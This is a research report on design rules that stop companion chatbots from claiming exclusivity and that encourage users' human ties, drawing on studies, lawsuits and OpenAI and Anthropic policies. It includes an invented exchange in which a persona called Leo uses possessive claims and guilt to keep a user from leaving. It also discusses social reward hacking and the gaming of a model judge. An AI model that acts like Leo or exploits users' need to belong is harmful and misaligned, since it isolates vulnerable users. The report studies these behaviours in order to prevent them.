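# Design rules for AI companion chatbots on emotional exclusivity and human connection

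## What companion chatbots are and how attachment to them forms

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that sustains a personal relationship with a user across many conversations. Replika and Character.AI, two of the best-known products sold for this purpose, offer a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character to talk to. People also come to use other chatbots as companions, as when someone who opened ChatGPT for help with an essay keeps coming back to talk about their day. In both cases, the replies come from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Design rules for companion chatbots aim to stop them from claiming to be a user's only, irreplaceable or permanent source of support, and to have them encourage the user's ties with other people.

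Several parties shape what a companion chatbot writes. A developer trains the underlying model. An operator, which may be a different company, makes the chatbot available to users. The operator usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The system prompt can define a persona, the name, character and manner that the chatbot presents. On Character.AI, users write many of the personas themselves.

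Researchers and lawmakers disagree about which products count as AI companions. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, defines them as chatbots designed for personalised and emotionally engaging interaction. Definitions like this miss most of the use of chatbots for company. In a 2025 British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, 79% had used an AI companion, but the "companion" they preferred was ChatGPT. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who seek emotional support from AI used a product marketed for companionship. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites both figures and concludes that policy gains nothing from separating companion products from other chatbots that people use for company.

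That conclusion is a little too strong, given the commission's own evidence. In one study of how chatbots handle adolescents' mental health emergencies, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, while companion chatbots did so 22.2% of the time. A product's label is a poor guide to who is at risk, but it gives some indication of how badly the product may fail. California's legal definition of a companion chatbot is broader than New York's, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

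### How attachment forms

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) gives the clearest breakdown of how teenagers become attached to companion chatbots. The researchers started with 895,600 public posts from 260 Reddit communities and used keyword scoring to cut these to 9,884. They then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to pick out 6,511 posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model marked as teenage were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. The researchers also used the model to extract quotations, and kept only those that matched the original text exactly, which left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. They used clustering software to group the quotations by meaning. Two of the researchers then reviewed the clusters, kept 53 topics and sorted them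 into seven themes.

Nobody verified the writers' ages. The researchers also instructed the extraction model to prioritise dependence, distress and the replacement of human support, so the collection overrepresents problems. It can show how attachment develops and what it feels like, but not how common it is or what causes it, and the researchers don't claim that it can. They also paraphrased users' words to protect their privacy, so the accounts below are close to what users wrote but are not quotations.

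The "responsive present" of the title comes from the chatbot replying to each user in the moment, in language that fits what the user has just written. Several users found it easier to disclose things because no real person was there to judge them, and one tried out different pronouns in a chat before using them with anyone else. The drawback is that instant affirmation can become easier than putting up with disagreement from a friend.

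The "shared past" depends largely on persistent memory, the use of information from earlier conversations in later ones. Users tried to keep this past intact by maintaining biographies for their characters, correcting them when they forgot details and copying old conversations into new accounts. One user described a character as dead after an update changed its personality. Another could have rebuilt a character on a different service but thought it would not feel like the same companion. This matters for any rule about irreplaceability because a chatbot can become irreplaceable to someone through accumulated history alone, even if none of its messages say so.

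The "social other" is a stable persona with apparent feelings. A name, a recognisable voice and expressions of preference or concern make it seem that someone is there. One user reported that a character acted upset whenever the user mentioned going away for a while. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. This user knew perfectly well that the chatbot was not real, so a reminder that they were talking to an AI would not have corrected any false belief.

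Namvarpour and colleagues argue that the three together create "perceived reciprocity", the sense that the relationship is mutual. A character in a novel can have a rich personality but cannot answer a reader, while ELIZA, an early chatbot, could answer but did not normally keep a lasting identity or a long shared history. Current companion chatbots combine all of these in one product.

Constant availability gives the components in this scheme many more chances to work, though it is not one of them. Parents may be busy and therapists need appointments, but a chatbot answers at two in the morning and requires nothing in return. One user wrote that getting so much from a chatbot had made it harder for real people to meet expectations. Another woke to find the site down and had a panic attack.

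### What rewards attachment

Training can produce some of this unintentionally. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones they rated highly. People often like warm replies that agree with them, so the model drifts toward sycophancy, which means affirming the user at the expense of accuracy. Users can easily grow fond of a chatbot that always affirms them.

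Operators also have financial reasons to encourage attachment. If income rises with time spent, an operator has a reason to keep conversations going. With a flat subscription, such as the $9.99 a month that Character.AI charged for its premium version, income depends more on renewals than on minutes, but attachment can encourage renewals too. One Reddit user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. This doesn't prove that companies set out to create attachment. JCOTS points out that risky features can arise without deliberate intent, and that little evidence yet establishes a general causal link between particular features and emotional harm. But the incentives do explain why an operator might be slow to remove a feature that makes it harder for users to leave.

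### Attachment, reliance and emotional dependence

Attachment is the bond a user feels with the chatbot, including the distress when something breaks it. Reliance is the habit of turning to the chatbot for something, such as comfort or practice at a hard conversation. A user is emotionally dependent when they rely on the chatbot for emotional support, find it hard to rely on it less, and that reliance harms other parts of their life. Laws define emotional dependence differently or not at all.

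The Reddit accounts show the difference between reliance and dependence. One user relied on a chatbot to rehearse romantic conversations and then found the confidence to confess to a crush. Another was dependent, using a chatbot almost daily while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Namvarpour and colleagues judge by what the chatbot displaces, not just by how often someone uses it. Displacement can be hard for others to see. One student did well in several difficult classes but took no pleasure in it and was still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

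Official accounts sometimes fail to distinguish attachment from dependence. JCOTS describes "emotional dependency or addiction" as deep attachment that leads to grief, anxiety and distress when a persona changes. But a person can grieve for a persona and still sleep, work and see friends. An auditor can find a possessive sentence in a single reply, whereas dependence shows over weeks, in parts of life that an operator mostly cannot observe. This is a good reason to base rules on chatbots' behavior rather than users' feelings.

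### Four behaviours in one exchange

This invented exchange shows the main behaviours that such rules target. Maya has been talking to a chatbot persona called Leo for four months. One evening she writes that she is going to bed early because she is seeing her friend Priya in the morning.

- Leo's reply begins, "Priya's nice, but nobody will ever get you the way I do." This is an *exclusivity claim*, a statement that the chatbot is the user's only, best or irreplaceable source of understanding or support.
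- It continues, "I love you. You know that, right?" This is *intimate framing*, which presents the chatbot as a romantic partner, family member or close friend with feelings for the user.
- Maya types goodnight, and the next message reads, "Already? I had something to tell you. Fine, leave me here on my own." This is *exit pressure*: the reply uses guilt, distress, curiosity or refusal to keep a user who is trying to leave. Here it combines curiosity with guilt.
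- Maya apologises and stays, and Leo's last message is "I'll always be here. Nothing will ever change between us." This is *simulated permanence*, a promise or design feature suggesting that the relationship will last indefinitely. The operator could retire the model next month.

Leo could instead have wished her a good night and suggested that she tell Priya about the bad week she had described. That would be a *human-connection prompt*, a reply or notice that encourages the user to contact or spend time with other people. The labels apply whether Maya is 15 or 45, although most of the binding rules protect only minors.

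### Where a rule can act

Someone who wanted to prevent Leo's replies could intervene at several points.

- Model training. The developer chooses the examples and ratings that shape the model's habits, so a change here reaches every product built on the model. It is also blunt. Training that suppresses possessive declarations may suppress them in a short story too, and because models generate replies by probability, it cannot guarantee that none will appear.
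- The system prompt. An operator can add an instruction against exclusivity claims in minutes. The instruction then has to hold against the persona's own description and a long conversation, and JCOTS cites research in which safeguards failed as conversations grew longer.
- An output filter. A separate program checks each reply before the user sees it. It may use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's replies against a written rule. A filter that looks at one reply at a time can catch a guilt-laden goodbye, but it will miss a pattern that builds up over weeks unless it also reads the history, at some cost to privacy.
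- The interface. Buttons, timers, notices and memory settings work regardless of what the model writes. An operator can make the exit easy to find and let users delete what the chatbot has stored about them.
- Law. A legislature or court cannot edit a reply. It can require developers and operators to act at one of the other points, decide whom the duty protects and attach a penalty.

Namvarpour and colleagues propose combining several of these controls in a "companion harness", a layer of software around the model that would manage memory and persona, check replies, and let users pause or leave. They leave testing it to future research.

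### How the question reached lawmakers

The death of a 14-year-old in Florida did much to bring companion chatbots to lawmakers' attention. Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. According to her complaint, one character asked him to "stay loyal to me" and to refuse other women's romantic interest, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without her. These details come from the order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took the allegations as true only to decide whether the case could proceed.

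Most of the mother's lawsuit against Google and Character.AI over her teenager's suicide could proceed. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, as Brittain (2025) reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*. The judge also accepted that the app was a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That distinction gives design rules some legal basis, but the ruling is preliminary.

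In September 2025 Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that companies had made chatbots "constantly available and possessive", estranging children from the people around them. Her requests in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) included a ban on "romantic or sensual" output to children, age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols, but none directly addressed possessiveness.

Her allegations never went to trial. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit but allowed 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court filings did not disclose the terms. By then Character.AI had barred under-18s, but not adults, from open-ended chat. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and that month *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at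 a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) still described the suit as settled. On December 2 Character.AI named a buyer that plans to keep the platform running but will not receive the accounts of under-18 users, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court hearing on the sale is due on December 7 and 8.

State legislatures moved faster than Congress. By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed chatbot laws, and JCOTS counts ten bills among them with specific provisions for minors. Several states wrote their rules for children partly because a White House executive order discouraged onerous state AI laws but exempted child safety protections.

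## What companion use does to loneliness and human contact

Rules against exclusivity claims are based partly on the fear that chatbots will take the place of people. Psychologists call this the displacement hypothesis, which holds that time and attention given to a technology leave people with less for each other, and that their well-being suffers as a result. Robert Kraut and colleagues raised this idea about the home internet in 1998, and Kraut also co-authored two of the 2026 studies described below.

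A chatbot could displace human contact directly, as when Maya stays up with Leo and cancels on Priya. It could also do so incidentally. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of ringing a parent loses a conversation that might have moved on to other subjects. But a chatbot might equally save people time that they then spend with friends, or give them the nerve to start a difficult conversation.

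### Why loneliness and heavy use go together

Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier than light users. Chatbot use may make people lonelier, lonely people may seek out chatbots, or something else, such as a move to a new city, may cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. A survey that measures everyone only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Following the same people over time can show whether loneliness or chatbot use changes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and that between 26% and 30% were using chatbots socially at any given point. People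 who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, four months later. Increases in chatbot use also came before increases in isolation.

That result depends on a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a stable trait that a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. The link could also be fragile. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk described the effects in both directions as small and cautioned against calling them a spiral, since other changes in people's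 lives could be driving both.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of any study of a product sold for companionship. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from one another) more intense than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people in person. People who spent less time with others also reported lower well-being. Multiplying the two effects shows that less in-person time could account for a drop in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations.

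This is consistent with displacement, as Zhang and colleagues say, but they measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. The results would look the same if people had turned to Character.AI because their friends had drifted away during the year. Another study from their lab has the same problem. It found lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

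### Relief within a session

Random assignment removes much of this confusion. If researchers decide by lottery who talks to a chatbot, lonely people are equally likely to be in either group, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several experiments with adults recruited online. In one, each person spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, using YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness on a 100-point scale fell from 33.5 to 26.8 in the chatbot group and from 38.4 to 31.3 in the stranger group. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The chatbot group had only 54 people and the stranger group 46, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension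 check. The results held when the researchers included them.

To test what brings the relief, De Freitas and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,381 people, giving the same language model three sets of instructions. The caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant reduced it by 2.1. A bot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no significant difference. Most of the companion's advantage was associated with how heard users said they felt. This makes writing rules slightly awkward, because the warmth that encourages attachment also seems to provide the comfort. But a chatbot can make someone feel heard without claiming that nobody else listens to them.

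In a week-long experiment, one group talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while a comparison group only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness dropped during every daily session, from an average of 36.6 before to 30.7 after. It also fell gradually over the week in both groups. The chatbot seems to have relieved loneliness each day, but the relief didn't build up over the week.

People in these experiments rated their loneliness right after the conversation, and many could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. De Freitas and colleagues partly addressed this in a final experiment by asking about loneliness only after the conversation, and the companion group was still less lonely. But feeling better at the end of a chat is weak evidence about how someone's friendships will be a month later.

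### Effects over weeks

The trials that lasted several weeks mostly found little or no effect on loneliness.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 981 people and more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

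In the same trial, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. 404 Media and others have reported this more alarming result, but it is not a randomised comparison. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, while participants decided how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked longer. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial also could not show how using one compares with not using one.

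In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either use a companion chatbot or play word games for three weeks. They found no overall effect on social health or relationships, but with so few people, they could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and about 2% in each of the other two groups, 404 Media reported. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling, but this did not make them less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners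 did. Li's explanation, in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), is that students had no chance to give Sam anything back.

The trial shows what people might give up if a chatbot replaces even slight human contact. The researchers point out that it doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. New students are also surrounded by potential friends, and Dunn, the senior author, thinks companions could be more valuable to people with fewer options, such as isolated older adults.

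### Growing attachment without lasting benefit

Design rules would change how a chatbot behaves, so the most relevant trial is one that varied this. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. They found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking. Pushing the model in that direction made it joke, express emotions, claim lived experience and disclose more about "itself". Pushing it the other way made it formal and distant. A multiplier between −1 and +1 set the direction and strength of the push. A user cannot talk the model out of this steering as easily as out of an instruction in a system prompt.

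Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned a census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional matters or politics, and to use a model that either could or could not draw on earlier chats.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, the relationship-seeking versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points, their sense of being understood by 10, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 6. The sadness grew over the month, especially in the last week, even as the sense of being understood declined.

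The researchers borrow a distinction from the study of addiction, between liking something and wanting it. By their classification, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that a relationship-seeking model leads to one additional case for every 23 people exposed to it, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. They call this pattern "dependency", a stronger term than their measurements support. They did not show that these people were losing sleep or neglecting their friends, so the pattern falls short of emotional dependence in the sense used here.

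Relationship-seeking improved mood during conversations by about 2.5 points, but this improvement shrank over the month. It had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). Those intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small effects, good or bad, at this level of use. But 20 ten-minute conversations add up to little more than three hours in a month, which is hardly enough to reduce the time people spend with friends. The trial did not cover use as heavy as talking to Leo for three hours a night.

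People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had only one conversation. People who had daily emotional conversations ended up with about the same emotional health as that group, while daily political conversations seemed to help. The researchers therefore suspect that the emotional conversations failed to help more than that they did direct harm, but they had not randomised people between the two studies.

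The intensity of relationship-seeking matters for rules too, because a rule that caught only extravagant declarations of love would miss the moderate warmth that made people most attached. Attachment peaked at a multiplier of about 0.5, and the most intense version put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale and found that models became more relationship-seeking each year, with a 2025 median of 0.28.

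### What happens when people stop

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of taking AI away from people who already used it. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to two groups. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

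Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the comparison group. This is a small change, about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. People in the two-week group also reported more social support (0.10) and more frequent contact in person (0.18). Two weeks after the block ended, those who answered a follow-up survey were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. The researchers found no effect on broader psychological well-being or on time spent working.

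Few of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion. For 84% of them, productivity was the most frequent use, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the block they asked family members for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. This is incidental displacement, and if Zhao and colleagues are right, a chatbot can reduce human contact without having a persona, declaring love or claiming to be special. Rules on what a chatbot tells users about their relationship would not prevent this.

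I would not lean too hard on a small effect from one trial.

Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the others. More of the two-week group finished (86% against 74%), although about a fifth of those finishers had used AI during the block. People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer gained most from giving it up, but those who spent the most time on it each day did not. This is hard to explain if chatbots displace human contact by taking up time, because the heaviest daily users should then have gained most.

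### What users get from companions

An average effect near zero can hide gains for some people and losses for others. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Users of both products valued replies that felt personal and emotionally in tune with them, as well as constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance, which no friend can offer. Many were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it had "real" human qualities, and some struggled to reconcile the relationship with what other people would think of it. Manoli and colleagues recruited current users, so their sample would tend to miss people who had a bad experience and quit.

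*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. These reports can't show what would have happened without the app, but they are a reason to be careful with rules that might make a chatbot respond coldly to someone in distress. The review also describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general well-being, compared with students without the app.

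Companions can also encourage human contact. In a 2026 experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the real conversation, the Association for Psychological Science reports. The teenager on Reddit who confessed to a crush had similarly rehearsed with a chatbot first.

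Companion chatbots may also help and harm the same person. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which emotionally intelligent companions could improve users' mental health while weakening their offline relationships. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and there is nothing else. It is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

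### Who needs protecting, and from what

Most binding rules protect only minors, but none of these trials enrolled children. The case for stricter rules for minors therefore rests on caution, accounts like those from Reddit, and cases like Sewell Setzer's. Kirk and colleagues produced attachment in a representative sample of adults with a few minutes of conversation a day, so the case cannot rest on adults being immune.

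People with few other relationships deserve more protection than their age alone would suggest, because they are more likely to turn to chatbots and have less human contact to lose. They may also get the most relief from a chatbot, so cutting off their access could hurt them. It makes more sense to let them keep using the chatbot but stop it from discouraging their other relationships.

The danger to guard against is that companion use slowly displaces human contact. A few weeks of moderate use seems to do little to the average person's loneliness, but no trial has followed heavy companion users for a year. No trial has tested exclusivity claims separately, either. Kirk and colleagues varied humour, emotion and self-disclosure together, so nobody knows how much a sentence like "nobody will ever get you the way I do" adds to the effect. The argument for banning that sentence is that it invites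 displacement and that a chatbot can comfort someone perfectly well without it.

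## Rules against claiming to be exclusive or irreplaceable

A rule that bans Leo's exact words to Maya, "nobody will ever get you the way I do", is easier to write than one that also covers other replies with the same effect and allows replies that only look similar.

### Forms of the claim

The same message can reach a user in several forms.

- The plainest is a claim of unique understanding, such as "only I understand you". It places the chatbot above everyone, including people Maya hasn't met yet.
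- A claim to be better than people makes a comparison, and often a partly true one. "Your friends get tired of hearing about this, and I never do" is hard to dispute, because friends do get tired.
- Jealousy treats time with someone else as an injury to the chatbot. The character in Megan Garcia's complaint that asked her son to "stay loyal to me" is an example. Maya can still see Priya, but she will feel guilty about it.
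- Running down friends and family attacks the alternatives and need not mention the chatbot at all. "Your mother has never really listened to you" is a judgment on someone the model knows only from Maya's messages, many of which she wrote when she was upset.
- A request for secrecy, such as "let's keep this between us", cuts Maya off from the people who might notice that something is wrong. It is most serious for a child, whose parents can't supervise what they don't know about.

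A model acting as judge could recognize a claim of unique understanding from its wording alone, but it would need the rest of the conversation to tell whether criticism of a user's mother is cruel or fair.

### The ethical case against it

Many users enjoy hearing that they have a special bond with a chatbot, so a rule against saying so needs a justification other than user complaints. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed one. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, usually treats those wants as fixed before the conversation starts. Kirk and colleagues point out that a long relationship with a chatbot can change them. If Leo gradually convinces Maya that her friends are a disappointment, it can then give her what she wants by keeping her away from them, so her satisfaction doesn't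 show that the relationship is good for her. "Socioaffective alignment" means aligning a system while accounting for this kind of influence.

One objection to exclusivity claims is that they are usually false. The model behind Leo has never met Priya, so it has no basis for ranking itself above her. But deception can't be the only objection. Data & Society, a research institute, spent more than a year talking to chatbot users, clinicians and developers about emotional support. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports that participants generally knew they were not talking to a human.

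Some exclusivity claims may be true. Kirk and colleagues take three features of close relationships from social psychology: each party's behaviour affects the other, past exchanges shape later ones, and the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one party's place. They expect personalisation to make users perceive all three in their relationship with a chatbot. After four months, "no other chatbot knows you like I do" could be accurate and still make Maya afraid to leave.

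The argument from exploitation applies to true exclusivity claims as well as false ones. In AI safety, reward hacking is when a system scores well on its training objective in a way its designers didn't intend. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. Kirk and colleagues describe a social version, in which a chatbot uses social cues to get longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Exclusivity claims fit this description because they exploit the need to belong, and they presumably work best on people who have few other ways to meet it. This can happen without anyone planning it, and Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when it is unintended, because people can at least learn to recognise a scammer.

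Companion chatbots can also harm people other than the user. Kirk and colleagues distinguish direct interference, such as chatbots telling users to leave their wives, from a slower effect in which a companion that never disagrees leaves someone less able to compromise with people who do. They treat this as a dilemma, since the same companion may relieve loneliness. The risk to other relationships is a good reason for a chatbot not to pull users away from people, but actively pushing users to seek out others needs a separate justification.

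Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, one of Kirk's co-authors, also led the company's 2024 report on the ethics of AI assistants. Kirk and colleagues draw on that report for a more positive standard, that a long relationship with an AI system should help a person become more of who they want to be. They also cite its point that reliance can grow out of practical tasks, such as managing someone's calendar and messages.

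Oduro recommends that US state legislators ban practices that encourage users to isolate themselves, restrict designs that foster dependence, and treat replies that reinforce extreme dependency as safety failures. Oduro wants these limits to protect users of all ages, not only minors.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic word the rule

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The October 27, 2025 version has a rule headed "Respect real-world ties", which says the assistant may not have any kind of relationship with a user that "undermines the user's capacity or desire" for meaningful human contact. The word "desire" extends the rule to someone who could still see friends but has stopped wanting to. The rule protects users of every age and has "root" authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither operators nor users can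 override a rule at that level.

OpenAI pairs the rule with examples of good and bad replies. When a user confesses romantic feelings, the bad reply returns them and adds, "I see you like they never could." The good reply warmly says that such feelings are fine if they don't lead the user to withdraw from what matters in life. When another user wants to stop talking to friends who never understand, the bad reply agrees that people let you down and suggests focusing on "what you already have here with me". The good reply suggests telling the friends how it feels. None of the four examples shows jealousy or a request for secrecy, so a model has to infer how to handle those cases from the rule's general wording.

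OpenAI's principles for users under 18, added in December 2025, promote offline relationships. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* also mentions extra care over requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. This seems to refer to teenagers asking ChatGPT to keep secrets, which is a different problem from a chatbot asking a teenager to keep one.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The document also lists fostering isolation among the things people often see as corrosive. It makes no distinction by age in this passage.

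The two approaches differ when a user has thought carefully and still prefers a chatbot to people. OpenAI's rule prohibits a relationship that removes the desire for human contact, whatever the user thinks of it. Anthropic's test seems to allow the same reliance, although the remark about isolation counts against it. Anthropic's test suits a housebound person for whom a chatbot is a sensible choice among poor options. It works less well for someone whose views the chatbot has already shaped, such as Maya, who after a year with Leo might sincerely endorse a life she would once have found sad.

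An auditor would also struggle to apply Anthropic's test. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports an attempt to measure something close to it, in which researchers used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, partly for their potential to leave users with value judgments that are not authentically their own. They rated only the potential, and a transcript does not show what a user would think on reflection. Moderate or severe cases appeared to increase over time in the feedback users chose to submit. The researchers do not attribute this to any particular model, because the mix of users who send feedback may have changed.

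Askell and colleagues prefer explained values to strict rules partly because of how training generalises. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, it might also learn to protect itself at the user's expense in other situations. A rule to mention friends in every reply could go wrong in the same way. Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, which are the qualities a regulator needs most.

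### How the wording reaches the replies

A published rule has no effect on a model until a developer trains or instructs the model to follow it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations and asked outside mental health experts to review them. Clinicians also wrote ideal replies to difficult messages. OpenAI then trained the model further to produce more replies like the good ones. Anthropic also uses its constitution in training. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the company expects the explanations in the text to make Claude more likely to adopt good values, but warns that Claude's replies might not always live up to them.

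A model judge can grade far more replies than people can. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the judge OpenAI uses to test its models against the Model Spec. The judge, a version of GPT-5, receives the whole Model Spec, a short conversation, the reply and a note on what compliance means in that case. It scores the reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply counts as compliant if the median is 6 or 7. A developer could also use such scores as a reward in training, but the model might then learn to get high scores instead of helping the user.

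Anthropic's experience with memory suggests that system prompt instructions are easy to get wrong. When the company gave Claude persistent memory in October 2025, it added instructions to keep a professional emotional distance and watch for signs of dependency, such as a user writing "talking to you helps". In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this remark is harmless and that the instructions would damage a wide range of conversations. He suggested using a separate classifier, a program that flags risky chats, if Anthropic really needed to watch for unhealthy relationships.

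Mowshowitz is right about the remark "talking to you helps." People write it when they feel better, and a chatbot that turns distant in response punishes them for saying so. The instruction treats a user's gratitude as if it were a chatbot's claim to be irreplaceable.

### OpenAI's results on emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, and reported how its replies had changed in conversations that suggest emotional reliance. The company looked for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to what this report means by emotional dependence. The figures cover ChatGPT users in general, not only minors.

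| How OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from recent ChatGPT traffic | GPT-5 before the update | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of the guides |
| Clinicians' ratings on difficult conversations (n=507) | GPT-4o, an older model | 42% fewer undesired answers |
| Automated scoring of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 before the update | Compliance rose from 50% to 97% |

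OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives more exact automated scores of 0.507 and 0.976, so the share of failing replies fell from about 49% to 2%, a drop of roughly 95%. The clinicians saw a drop less than half as large. Mowshowitz concluded that the automated test needs an upgrade to be meaningful.

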